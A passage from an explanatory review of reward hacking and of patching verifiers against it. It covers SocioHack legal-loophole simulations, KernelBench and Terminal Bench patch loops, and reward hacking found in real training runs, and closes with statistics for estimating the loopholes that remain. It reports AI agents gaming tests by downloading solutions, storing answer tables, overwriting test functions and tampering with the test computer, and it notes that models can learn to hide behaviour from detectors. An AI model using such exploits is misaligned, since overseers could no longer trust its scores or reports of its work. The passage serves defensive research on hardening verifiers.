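| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The researchers conclude that the process "does not converge to stability" because patches keep redirecting the search towards subtler loopholes. The total number of loopholes kept growing, but this could happen even if the process were slowing down. If each round had six plans, as in the shorter runs, the model wrote 600 plans per environment, of which about one in nine revealed a new loophole in the airline rules and only one in 50 did in the salary cap.

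The scores also suggest that the later loopholes were less valuable. Three of the five runs reached their best score by round 12, and the airline run did so in its first round, before any new patches. The simulator reduces each plan to actions from a fixed list, so the model may have found the best combination early. Scores then fell in most of the runs, probably because the patches had ruled out the most profitable plans.

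The final column is the hardest to reconcile with the claim of endless loopholes. Passing appears to mean that a plan is properly formed and obeys all the patches. The researchers don't count a plan that breaks a patch as a loophole, so in four of the five environments, the last round found no new loopholes.

One round is a small sample, though. The airline figure of 17% is probably one plan in six. If a fifth of all plans still passed, a round of six would contain no passing plan about a quarter of the time. This would happen in four environments at once only about one time in 200, so the pass rates had probably become low in most of them.

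A low pass rate could mean that the loopholes had closed or that the patches had become too strict. Dozens of rules, each written to block a particular plan, may together rule out legitimate plans too. The KernelBench verifier had this problem at round 8, when it rejected every test attack and would have seemed finished if researchers had not also tested honest solutions, all of which it rejected.

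The model may also have got stuck. Training strengthens plans that earn more than the average of their group. If all six plans break a patch, they all earn zero, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the round. The main experiments also had no term to pull the model back towards its original behaviour. The model could therefore keep writing forbidden plans even if loopholes remained.

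An honest solver would have helped distinguish these explanations. If an ordinary, legitimate plan still passed at round 100, the patches could not have banned everything. A newly trained attacker could then have tested whether the old one was stuck. SocioHack's loop had no such solver, so the experiment doesn't show either that patching converged or that it can't converge.

Liu and colleagues have some evidence for their interpretation. They report that in both the drug patent and credit card cases, later, low-scoring plans often used the same trick as earlier ones, but in language that complied better with the patches. They blame patches that targeted a plan's visible form instead of the mechanism behind it, much as a ban on breaking white vases doesn't protect blue ones.

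This is good evidence that those patches were too narrow. It is weaker evidence about whether the loop can end acceptably, which depends on how the remaining tricks score against the best honest plan. Without scores for honest plans, nobody can tell which of the late loopholes still mattered.

The first patch in the simulation resembles a 2003 US law that limited how often a drug patent holder could delay a generic competitor. The next ones resemble a 2013 Supreme Court decision on payments for delaying competition, and later ones resemble bills that Congress had still not passed in 2026. Lawmakers have been working on these loopholes for more than two decades without finishing, although politics may explain much of the delay.

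### Bigger penalties and planted loopholes

Liu and colleagues also tested whether harsher penalties would discourage the model. In a social media environment, for example, the original rules deduct 10 points if the platform removes a post and 100 if it suspends the account. They multiplied all such deductions by values from 0 to 20 across the historical environments.

Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many of the historical amendments the model eventually rediscovered. Even when penalties were 20 times their original size, the model rediscovered most of them. This makes sense because a larger penalty doesn't cover more behaviour. For example, deducting 2,000 points for a suspended account doesn't affect a plan that avoids suspension. The experiment measured only whether the model ever found each loophole, so larger penalties may still have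 made it use some of them less often.

Changes to the training process didn't help much either. The most effective change was making the model's output less random. In the three environments where the researchers tried this, the average share of amendments rediscovered fell from 70% to 57%, probably because the model explored fewer ideas.

The researchers report that discovery levelled off much earlier in the environments with planted loopholes, but the difference is small in their figures for the trained model. In the fictional worlds, the first five distinct discoveries accounted for 97% of all the matches the model ever made with the planted list, compared with 93% in the historical environments. By the tenth discovery, progress had nearly stopped in both.

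This levelling off doesn't show that the environments had run out of loopholes, because the measure counts only loopholes on the researchers' list, and the model matched only about half of the planted ones. Roughly a third of its distinct strategies in the invented and fictional settings matched nothing on the list, compared with 13% in the historical ones. Some of these may be loopholes that the designers added by accident. Researchers can use a planted list to check whether an attacker finds particular faults, but not to tell when it has found them all.

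### What made KernelBench easier?

KernelBench and Terminal Bench make a fairly clean comparison because the same team used the same models for attack and repair on both. One difference is that KernelBench tasks share more checking code, so a patch to the timer protects every KernelBench task. Terminal Bench tasks share only some general code for running tests. Most of their checks are specific to one task, so patching a check usually helps only that task. Similarly, in SocioHack, a patch to the airline rules does nothing for drug patents.

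A program can also measure the result in KernelBench, because the correct output is known and speed is a number. The attackers mostly exploited how the verifier took these measurements, and the fixers could improve that without deciding what a good program is. Some Terminal Bench tasks are nearly as precise, but others include requirements that are hard to test. SocioHack's score can measure how much money a traveller saves, but not whether the plan respects the purpose of the airline's rules, so the author of each patch has to judge what that purpose was.

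The third difference is the interface between the optimizer and the verifier. A KernelBench agent submits one file in a prescribed form. The file can contain harmful code, but the verifier can isolate it from the reference program and the timer. A Terminal Bench agent can change the computer on which the tests will later run, so there is much more to protect. SocioHack accepts any plan that a model can describe in prose. Its simulator translates the plan into a fixed list of actions, so a patch that responds to wording may block one plan and allow another that has the same effect.

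These three features fit the results well, but the experiments didn't vary them separately. SocioHack also had a different attacker, which trained during the experiment, and had no honest solver. The quality of the loop matters as well as the domain. With a later method, Zeng and colleagues cut Claude Opus 5's attack success rate on Terminal Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%, according to Rajan.

### Patching during large training runs

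Companies that train AI agents have to patch many kinds of environment at once. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents. They used 147 environments, including programming, science, finance and games. Every one to three days, they checked 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for problems.

Over the whole run, the researchers made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, the collections of code that define the environments. This total includes repairs to crashes, broken tasks and unfair grading as well as fixes for loopholes. The most widespread hacking problem, found in 60 environments, was that feedback, error messages or other data revealed part of the reference answer. The researchers dealt with it by making the environments report only correctness, scores and counts. A rule like this covers many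 possible leaks because nobody has to predict which part of the answer might be revealed.

After narrower fixes, agents often switched to another exploit. Some programming tasks used bugs that developers had already fixed in public software, so agents could find the solutions in the projects' stored history. Zarov and colleagues removed that history. In a later audit of one set of tasks, agents had instead downloaded the solution from a public website in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. Downloading the solution was a nearest unblocked strategy that arose in an ordinary training run.

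Another group of agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The verifier also used copies of the public test programs with different variable names and spacing, to catch agents that had stored the answers. One agent built a table of answers and ignored names and spacing when looking them up. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289.

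The researchers tried deeper alterations, such as writing the same numbers in a different form, and the table then failed on 98.6% of the programs. But another table might work despite those alterations too. Zarov and colleagues summarize the lesson as "Close the property, not the symptom," and consider the complete fix to be a new set of programs for every test, because nobody can store answers to programs that don't exist yet.

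Like the KernelBench patches, a few of their new checks blocked honest work. They recommend measuring this in real sessions and making blocks reversible. They also first noticed many types of fault from the agents' behaviour rather than from reading the code. This supports running the optimizer as part of the loop, provided somebody examines what it does.

*MiMo-V2.6* went further before training began. After each clean-up, the team ran its attacking agent again, repeating the cycle until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. The team still expected the model to discover new shortcuts as it improved, so they continued to audit the model's work. A grader also gave zero reward to any coding attempt that it confirmed as cheating.

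Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% throughout training. This is a good result for a long run, but each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so even a 1% rate would mean about 250 cheats per step. The figure also excludes cheats that the grader missed. The low rate may not be due entirely to the environments, since the developers had also trained the model on examples in which it recognized and corrected its own cheating.

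Zarov and colleagues separately examined 2,698 MiMo coding tasks and found that 519 still contained the solution in the stored project files. The attacking agent may have cleared a different version of the tasks. If it cleared this version, it missed a simple fault in almost a fifth of them.

Expert repair can leave many loopholes too. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2, a set of software tasks, spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the original 731 tasks. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack a sample of 100 of the remaining tasks, once with access to the tests and once without. It found exploits in 23 of them. For each of the 23, Rajan produced a test that accepted the reference solution and rejected the exploit, so the faults could be repaired once found.

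Simple precautions can still greatly reduce exploits. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as analysing data and searching computer logs. The original environments left some grading information where the models could read it, as public benchmarks often do. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grading code, checked intermediate steps and randomized some of the data. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%).

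Thaman hardened the environments only once and didn't train the models against the new version, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have found ways around it. In another test, Thaman made the honest solutions harder without adding any loopholes, and exploit rates rose in all 13 models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 13.9% to 22.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 1.8%, although the sample was too small to be sure about any one model with such a low rate. An environment that seems secure on easy tasks may therefore need more patches when the tasks become harder.

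## Can designers close loopholes before a stronger optimizer finds them?

If harder tasks lead models to more exploits, a more capable optimizer may find even more. Designers must close every loophole that scores higher than the best acceptable behaviour, because the optimizer needs only one. If there are 100 such loopholes and designers have an independent 99% chance of closing each, they have only about a 37% chance of closing them all.

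A simple model shows how much the amount of searching matters. Suppose one option in 100,000 is a loophole of this kind and the designers check 1,000 options at random. The chance that they find none is

(1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

An optimizer that tries a million random options finds ten on average. Its chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000.

Some loopholes are easier to stumble on than others. The table gives both sides the same budgets as before and looks at one loophole at a time:

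| Share of random options that use the loophole | Chance that designers miss it in 1,000 tries | Chance that the optimizer finds it in a million tries | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | Nearly 100% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Nearly 100% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | Nearly 100% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | Nearly 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 in a billion | Nearly 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

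The designers catch the common loopholes, and the optimizer probably never finds the rarest. The trouble comes from those in between.

A bigger budget helps the designers a lot. If they get a million tries, like the optimizer, there is at most a 25% chance that they miss any given loophole and the optimizer finds it, however common or rare the loophole is. (If each side misses it with probability q, the chance is q(1 − q), which is largest when q is 1/2.) But with 20 separate loopholes near that 25% limit, the optimizer would still have about a 99.7% chance of finding at least one that the designers missed.

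Designers and optimizers both search selectively rather than at random. Designers can reason about causes, so someone who sees a robot break a white vase can protect the blue ones before any of them break. They can also read the specification. If a reward counts only visible clutter, a designer can predict that the robot might hide things. And they can use AI to search for loopholes. Training, meanwhile, can reach a one-in-a-billion option through many small changes that each raise the score a little.

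### The options people don't think of

The random model may also overstate human foresight, because people tend to overlook particular kinds of options. In what Arbital calls an "unforeseen maximum", a programmer considers some ways of satisfying an objective, finds that the highest-scoring one is good, and concludes that an AI with this objective will do it. But the AI searches a larger set of options, which contains one that scores higher and is much worse.

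The page's main example comes from a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an AI should maximize its gains in compressing sensory data. He expected this to motivate science and art. A scientific law compresses data, for example, because one formula can replace a long table of measurements. In the question session, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would instead build devices that encrypt very regular streams of 1s and 0s and later reveal the key. An encrypted stream looks random and hardly compresses at all until the AI has the key, when it shrinks to almost nothing. The AI would therefore get an enormous gain in compression without learning anything worthwhile.

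Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests several reasons why people overlook weird options. They usually search for solutions they would be happy with, so nobody trying to open a stuck jar thinks of dynamite. They don't look for solutions outside the usual patterns of human experience unless they make an effort. They may also stop at an option that helps, without asking whether another would score higher.

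The page includes an objection to its first explanation, which is that people can clearly consider options they dislike, as chess players do when they search for moves they would hate to see. According to the page, this takes a deliberate change of perspective, which people may not make when they feel warmly about the AI they are imagining.

This bias matters more because high-scoring options are often strange. Arbital cites computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extremes. For example, an AI that maximizes the number of smiling faces would make each face tiny. So the optimizer tends to choose the kinds of options that people examine least.

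The evidence for this psychology is thin. It is mainly a few proposals for AI goals, and nobody has built the systems to see what they would do. The Schmidhuber case also shows that people can find strange options quickly, since Yudkowsky thought of one during the question session. That is a good reason to have someone else attack a specification instead of relying on its author to imagine what could go wrong.

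The board game Go provides firmer evidence that a search can find things experts don't foresee. Dharna and colleagues collect 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who worked on them, including the 2016 match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. One of AlphaGo's moves was so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some in favour of its own.

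These surprises were welcome because the rules of Go define a win exactly. If the objective were flawed, a search this good could find loopholes that generations of experts had missed. But the collection consists of memorable cases, so it can't show how often experts fail to foresee what an AI will do.

### The loophole principle

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) describes the loophole principle. If a machine is intelligent enough and has an incentive to produce some result, people generally can't stop it with a list of prohibitions, because it will find another way to achieve that result or an equivalent one. Russell would therefore remove the incentive by building machines that are uncertain about what people want and try to learn it.

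The book's opening chapter gives an example in which the algorithm needs very little intelligence. Social media companies design algorithms to maximize the chance that users click on what they see. An algorithm can do this by showing people things they like, but according to Russell, it does better by changing users so that they become more predictable, and people with more extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. Researchers still disagree about how far this has happened in practice, but the example shows how an objective can reward something its designers never considered.

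*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) claims that restrictions will fail by default against a sufficiently powerful agent, partly because the agent can take actions that nobody foresaw. This claim is one premise of an argument that powerful AI could cause human extinction.

The word "sufficiently" makes both claims hard to test. If a prohibition stops today's AI, a defender of the principle can reply that the AI wasn't intelligent enough. Both claims also hold only if a way around the prohibition exists. No amount of intelligence will beat perfect play at noughts and crosses, because there is no winning line. So the loophole principle is most convincing in domains with many possible strategies, and where the patches leave the original incentive in place, as the limit on moving material did in the story of the flooded workplace.

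Human lawmaking offers some support. The forum post *can we rely on law*, which responds to the simulated laws of Liu and colleagues, gives many examples of people designing around rules. In 2022 the US government restricted exports of AI chips that could exchange data above a certain speed, and Nvidia designed chips that stayed under the limit. The government revised the limit in 2023, and Nvidia responded with another chip. A new licensing scheme followed in 2025.

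The post argues that lawmakers could still have the advantage over AI systems looking for loopholes, as long as they prepare. They can draft in private for months with the best models, control how disputes are decided, and limit where and how companies do AI research. The post predicts that lawmakers will lose if they carry on as usual, because legislation is slow and public, companies can adapt quickly and privately, and one successful loophole may be enough.

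The post suggests, among other things, forbidding everything that isn't licensed. Arbital recommends a similar approach for AI, in which the system considers only approved kinds of plan instead of searching everything outside a list of prohibitions. Designers then don't have to imagine every bad option, but they must make sure that nothing on the approved list is bad, and they lose any good options they leave off it.

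### A critic with a list of known tricks

Mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve routinely had to deal with this problem, because its search found loopholes they hadn't foreseen. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that calculates the score. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but it can exploit mistakes in it.

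*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 experiments over three months. The mathematicians could test each set-up with little compute before starting a full run. At this stage, an AI critic looked for patterns that often lead to reward hacking. AlphaEvolve's developers had already seen these patterns and described them in the critic's instructions.

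The critic caught common problems before the search began, but new hacks still often appeared during the runs. In one case, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it. Another user said it was often cheating when they "thought it was doing well."

A full run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long, so nobody could read them all. Instead, the mathematicians watched the scores and looked at pictures of the results. They often started with a short run to see what would go wrong, then changed the set-up and started again. This manual patching worked well enough for several of them to publish new mathematics, although they said closing the loopholes took a lot of effort.

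Bäuerle and colleagues didn't count the hacks or compare runs with and without the critic, so the study can't show how much the critic helped. They also acknowledge that they have limited evidence that many of their tools are effective. But the users' experience fits the simple model. Designers can screen for loopholes that have come up many times, while rarer ones may appear only after a long search.

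### Weaker models repair, stronger models attack

A critic that searches for new exploits should do better than one that works from a list of known ones. Zeng and colleagues tested this in October 2026, and also asked whether such a critic could still work if it was weaker than the models it was defending against. If it can, designers could use current models to prepare for stronger ones.

GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's weaker models, acted as both attacker and fixer on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all stronger models, then attacked the repaired tasks. Each had three attempts per task and no information about the repair process.

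Before any patching, the researchers separated the verifier from the agent so the agent could no longer tamper with the computer that runs the tests. The system copies only certain files from the agent's workspace into a clean one and runs the tests there. The list of permitted files is a small version of the approved list that Arbital recommends. It starts fairly broad, and the fixer can shorten it later.

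The patching loop then ran for up to 15 rounds. As in the loop by Zhong and colleagues, the attacker had up to three tries at cheating in each round and could read the verifier's code, to make up for its weakness. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, the most successful of the three attackers:

| Stage | Attacks that worked without the verifier's code | Attacks that worked with the code | Honest attempts accepted |
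|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Round 0 (separation only) | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Round 2 | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Round 5 | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| Round 10 | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| Round 15 | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

For attackers without the code, separation accounted for most of the drop in success rate, before the loop had written any patches. The patches then cut the remaining rate by more than half, but nearly all of that reduction came in the first five rounds. The change from round 5 to round 15 was about three attacks out of 306, which could easily be chance.

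Separation hardly helped against attackers who had the code. The first two rounds of patching lowered their success rate by 19 points, and the next 13 rounds lowered it by another 14. The rate was still falling at the end, so more rounds would probably have helped a little.

Some of the slowdown may reflect Luna's limits rather than a shortage of loopholes, because work on a task can stop once Luna fails three times in a row. When Opus could read the code, it still cheated successfully on 73 of the 102 tasks in at least one of its three attempts.

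The other two attackers, Sol and Gemini, followed a similar pattern. With the code, Sol's success rate fell from 82.4% on the original tasks to 49.3% after the loop, and Gemini's fell from 83.3% to 40.2%. Without the code, both ended at about 8%. Sol also judged which successes counted as cheating, including its own, so these figures depend partly on its judgment.

Separation was particularly effective against known exploits. The researchers gave Opus descriptions of eight publicly reported exploits, but not the verifier's code. Its success rate fell from 95.4% on the original tasks to 18.3% after separation and 5.2% after the loop, even though Luna had never seen the descriptions. The descriptions had helped Opus on the original tasks, but after separation it did worse with them than without, probably because they led it to try exploits that no longer worked.

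After the loop, known exploits still worked on only 7% of tasks, compared with 92% in the earlier experiment by Zhong and colleagues, which patched Terminal Bench without this kind of separation. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what separation adds. But removing the agent's access to the test computer closes a whole class of loopholes, including some that a weak attacker would never have found.

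### One big repair or many small ones

Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting many attacks before repairing everything at once, which could save designers effort. For each task, Luna had up to 45 tries at cheating the separated but unpatched verifier. A fixer then studied up to 15 successful attacks and made a single repair.

| Method | Attacks by Opus that worked without the code | Attacks that worked with the code | Honest attempts accepted |
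|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair, with checks to protect honest work | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, without those checks | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Full loop, with checks | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The loop was clearly better at stopping attacks, but it also cost about six times as much, so the comparison doesn't by itself show that repeating the search caused the improvement. The results after two rounds are more informative. By then, Luna had made at most six new attacks on each task, compared with up to 45 for the single repair, yet Opus's success rate with the code had already fallen to 76.8%, well below the 83.3% left by the single repair with the same checks.

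A task to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, shows why new attacks are more useful than a large collection of old ones. After separation, the agent could still replace the real tests with its own. The single repair and the loop both fixed this by adding tests that the agent couldn't replace, but these tests compared results using an outside function that the agent could interfere with.

The single repair stopped there. In the loop, Luna attacked the new tests and found the weakness. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, Luna overwrote it, and the fixer then built the comparison into the tests themselves. After further attacks, the fixer added patches against made-up answers and skipped tests. In the final evaluation, Opus could read the code. It beat the single repair in all three attempts but failed all three times against the loop's version.

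Some loopholes appear only when a patch creates or exposes them, so no collection of attacks on the original verifier would include them. Attackers also have little reason to look for a difficult exploit while an easy one still works, so many of the collected attacks may use the same few weaknesses.

### What access to the code is worth

Luna's access to the verifier's code mattered more than the number of rounds. Zeng and colleagues ran the loop again without that access, and after 15 rounds Opus's success rate without the code was 25.8%, not much below the 30.1% achieved with separation alone. With access, Luna had reduced the rate to 18.3% in two rounds.

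When Opus could read the code, its success rate was 91.2% after the loop in which Luna couldn't read it, compared with 63.1% after the loop in which Luna could. The loop without access cost only about a third as much, presumably because it often stopped early when Luna found nothing.

A weak model that can read the verifier finds many of the loopholes that a stronger model would find without reading it. But reading the verifier also helps attackers. On the repaired Terminal Bench tasks, Opus's attacks succeeded about five times as often when it could read the code.

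The contrast is even greater on KernelBench, where the verifier has to run the submitted program to time it, so a separate workspace isn't enough. The researchers also moved the timing into a separate process. They then ran the loop on 53 tasks with GPT-5.6 Terra, another model weaker than the three attackers:

| Attacker | Without the code: original tasks | Without the code: separation only | Without the code: after the loop | With the code: separation only | With the code: after the loop |
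|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% | 0% | 0% | 96.9% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 74.2% | 44.0% |

Before the first patch, a test using only attackers without the code would have made the verifier look almost perfect. Even after the last patch, each attacker with the code could still cheat on at least three-quarters of the tasks. These figures leave out smaller cheats, because an attack counted as successful only if it reported a speed at least ten times the reference program's.

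These results make the earlier success on KernelBench look less complete. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the test attacks that fell to 0% also came from models that couldn't read the verifier. The patches may have left many loopholes that a better-informed attacker could have used.

The researchers also tested 155 tasks from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. The loop helped on these tasks too, but less. The three attackers still succeeded 20% to 35% of the time without the code and 66% to 74% of the time with it. Gemini's honest success rate also fell from 92.5% to 84.5%, so the patches seem to have blocked some legitimate solutions.

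Extra attempts didn't fully make up for the attackers' lack of information. On the repaired Terminal Bench tasks, 12.1% of Opus's attempts without the code succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, as in the random model, at least one of three attempts should have worked on 32% of tasks, but the actual figure was 17.6%. The successes were concentrated on certain tasks, and Opus failed every time on most of the others. Three attempts are too few to show what a patient attacker could do, but the pattern suggests that repeating a blind attack brings smaller gains than the random model predicts.

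Money was not the main obstacle for the designers. The loop's recorded cost averaged $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench, excluding some of the checks. The designers could afford many more rounds, or more attempts before the loop stops. They could also use the strongest model available as the attacker. The experiment excluded that option by design, because its purpose was to test whether weaker models would be enough.

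Fifteen rounds and access to the code did not produce a verifier that could withstand a stronger attacker with the same access. Designers can try to keep the code secret, but public benchmarks often publish theirs. Secrecy may also become less effective if a model trains against the verifier and gradually learns from its scores what passes. The attackers in this experiment did not train this way, so a model that does might do better without the code than they did.

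## How can anyone tell that no serious loophole is left?

Designers usually stop patching when the attacker stops finding exploits. That may happen because few loopholes remain or because the attacker is bad at finding them, and designers can't tell which from the lack of new exploits alone.

Zhong and colleagues ran their KernelBench loop in four versions, varying whether the attacker could read the verifier's code and whether fixers shared patches between tasks. The table shows how often their test attacks, by stronger models without the code, beat the resulting verifiers:

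| Version of the loop | When it stopped | Gemini 3.1 Pro: known exploits | Gemini 3.1 Pro: free attacks | Claude Opus 4.7: known exploits | Claude Opus 4.7: free attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patches | – | 62% | 76% | 44% | 61% |
| No code, no sharing | Round 2 | 52% | 20% | 44% | 61% |
| Sharing only | Round 5 | 6% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Code only | Round 8 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Code and sharing | Still finding exploits after 14 rounds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

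The version that stopped first left the weakest verifier, and its patches made no difference to Claude's success rates. The version that never stopped on its own left a verifier that none of the test attacks could beat. Each version was run only once and tested on one task, so the exact ranking may be partly luck, but the failure to find a loophole at round 2 clearly came from a poor search.

### What a run of failures can show

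Suppose each attack has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, a clean run would be surprising, so statisticians use the value of p that makes it exactly 5% as a 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

The limit is about 6% after 49 failed attacks and about 1% after 300. After three, the exact formula gives 63%.

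The loop stops working on a task once the attacker fails three times in a row. An attacker that succeeds half the time will do that in one round out of eight. If it kept that success rate through ten rounds, the loop would have a 74% chance of stopping too early. The tries aren't fully independent, because the attacker can learn from its failures, but three is still very few.

A short test can be more informative about a large group of tasks than about any one of them. Across the three benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues used, Claude Opus 5 could initially cheat on 295 tasks without reading the verifier's code. After patching, it failed to cheat in all three attempts on 201 of them. This is good evidence that cheating became harder overall. It is much weaker evidence about any one of the 201, because a task on which one attack in five still works would pass this test about half the time.

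The limit also applies only to the attacker that ran the test, under the same conditions. Attackers without the verifier's code failed 49 times to think of slowing down KernelBench's reference program, which correctly suggests that such attackers would rarely think of it. But attackers who could read the code successfully slowed the program down twice.

Each patch also changes the verifier and may open a new loophole, so an attacker's earlier failed attempts to find one become weaker evidence that no serious loophole is left.

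### How likely is the next discovery to be new?

Successful attacks also provide information about the loopholes that remain. Suppose designers collect 50 attacks before patching anything and sort them by the weakness each one exploited. Three common weaknesses account for 42 attacks, two others appear twice each, and four appear only once.

If the designers shuffle the attacks and pick one, there is a 4 in 50 chance that no other attack used the same weakness. That attack would have been a new discovery if it had come last. So the chance that the next attack reveals a new weakness is roughly 8%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

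chance of a new type ≈ f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of observations.

Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives related formulas that biologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. One estimates the number of unseen types as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. In this example that is 16/4, or four more weaknesses. Another 100 attacks should then reveal about 3.4 of them, and the chance that the next attack reveals a new weakness would fall to about 1.1%.

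The estimated number of unseen types is often too low, because very rare types seldom appear in the sample. A 1% chance of discovering a new loophole could come from one loophole that 1% of attacks use, or from 10,000 loopholes, each used by one attack in a million.

Böhme became interested in the problem partly through a meeting with a company that sells a fuzzer, a program that tests software with large numbers of generated inputs. The fuzzer can help certify medical devices, but the certification scheme didn't specify how much testing was enough. The company's researchers relied mostly on experience to decide when to stop.

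*STADS* (2018) treats each distinct behaviour of a program like a species, which gives testers something to count even if they have found no errors. Suppose they run a million tests without an error, and 20 parts of the program run in exactly one test each. The estimated chance that the next test reaches a new part is then at most 20 in a million. If an error would also count as new behaviour, the chance of finding one is no higher.

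If the tests are independent, the 3/n rule gives a tighter upper limit here, 3 in a million. The count of rare behaviours is still useful because it shows whether the search is reaching new parts of the program and should therefore continue.

The simple estimate can be badly wrong when many parts always run together. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth test takes a rare path. After that test, 1,021 parts have run only once, and the formula gives a probability of 10.21, which is impossible. They instead count the tests that reached at least one part that has run only once. Three of the 100 tests did, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the original method's.

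The original method tends to be too cautious. Testers who waited for it to reach a chosen threshold would waste about seven times as much testing time as they would with the new method.

### When the searcher changes

These estimates assume that future attacks will be drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Böhme says the assurance covers an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similarly or less efficient fuzzer. It also covers only errors that the testers can recognize and the fuzzer can reach. If a phone app fails only when the battery is low, and the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, it will never find the fault, however many tests it runs.

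A further problem is that the searcher may learn. As a fuzzer learns from earlier tests, its chance of finding a particular error rises. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* and develop estimators that allow for it. Such corrections can help while one searcher gradually improves, but they can't predict what a different and much stronger model will do.

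For example, 3,000 failed attacks would give a limit of about 0.1%. If the attacker then trains on its scores, an exploit it used once in 100,000 attempts may become one it uses half the time. The 0.1% limit would then hold only for the untrained attacker. The Good–Turing estimate fails in the same way, because the frequencies it depends on have changed.

Training a model against a detector can also teach it to hide a behaviour instead of giving it up, so the detector stops flagging the behaviour even though it continues.

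### A finite or an unending supply of faults

Software engineers have tried to use the rate at which they find faults to predict how many remain. Their reliability growth models differ in whether they assume that the total number of faults is finite.

The Jelinski–Moranda model, from the 1970s, assumes that a program has a fixed number of faults, that all are equally easy to notice, and that every repair is perfect. If a program has 100 faults and each has a 1% chance per hour of being found, testers find about one an hour at first. After 50 repairs they find about one every two hours, and the last fault takes 100 hours to find on average.

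The Goel–Okumoto model also has a finite supply. It gives the expected number of faults found by time t as

a(1 − e^(−bt)),

which levels off at a. The Musa–Okumoto model uses

α ln(βt + 1),

which rises more and more slowly but never levels off. According to Mičko, Chren and Rossi (2022), in *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, such infinite models allow for repairs that introduce new faults.

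With a and α set to 100, and b and β to 0.01, both predict about one fault an hour at the start:

| Hours of testing | Faults found, finite model | Faults found, infinite model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.1 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 63 | 69 |
| 200 | 86 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 240 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 462 |

After 20 hours, the gap of 0.1 faults is far smaller than the random variation of about four faults either way. At 200 hours, the curves are clearly different, but by then testers would have found 86% of the finite supply. Real testers also have to estimate a, b, α and β from the same data, which makes it even harder to tell the models apart.

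Mičko and colleagues fitted both the finite and the infinite model to the fault records of 88 open-source projects. On average, the finite model explained 93.5% of the variation in the number of faults found, and the infinite model explained 93.1%.

Li, Dohi and Okamura (2023), in *Are Infinite-Failure NHPP-Based Software Reliability Models Useful?*, compared 11 finite and 11 infinite models using a standard measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters. On seven of the eight data sets that recorded the time of every failure, the best finite and best infinite models scored within two points of each other, which is usually too close to choose between them. On five of the eight data sets with weekly totals, a finite model fitted better by about 5 to 31 points.

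But a model that fits past faults closely can still forecast badly. When Li and colleagues used only the first 20% of a data set, the best finite model's forecast error was 44 times smaller than the best infinite model's in one case and 20 times larger in another. Designers early in a patching loop wouldn't know which case they were in.

### Why large systems improve slowly

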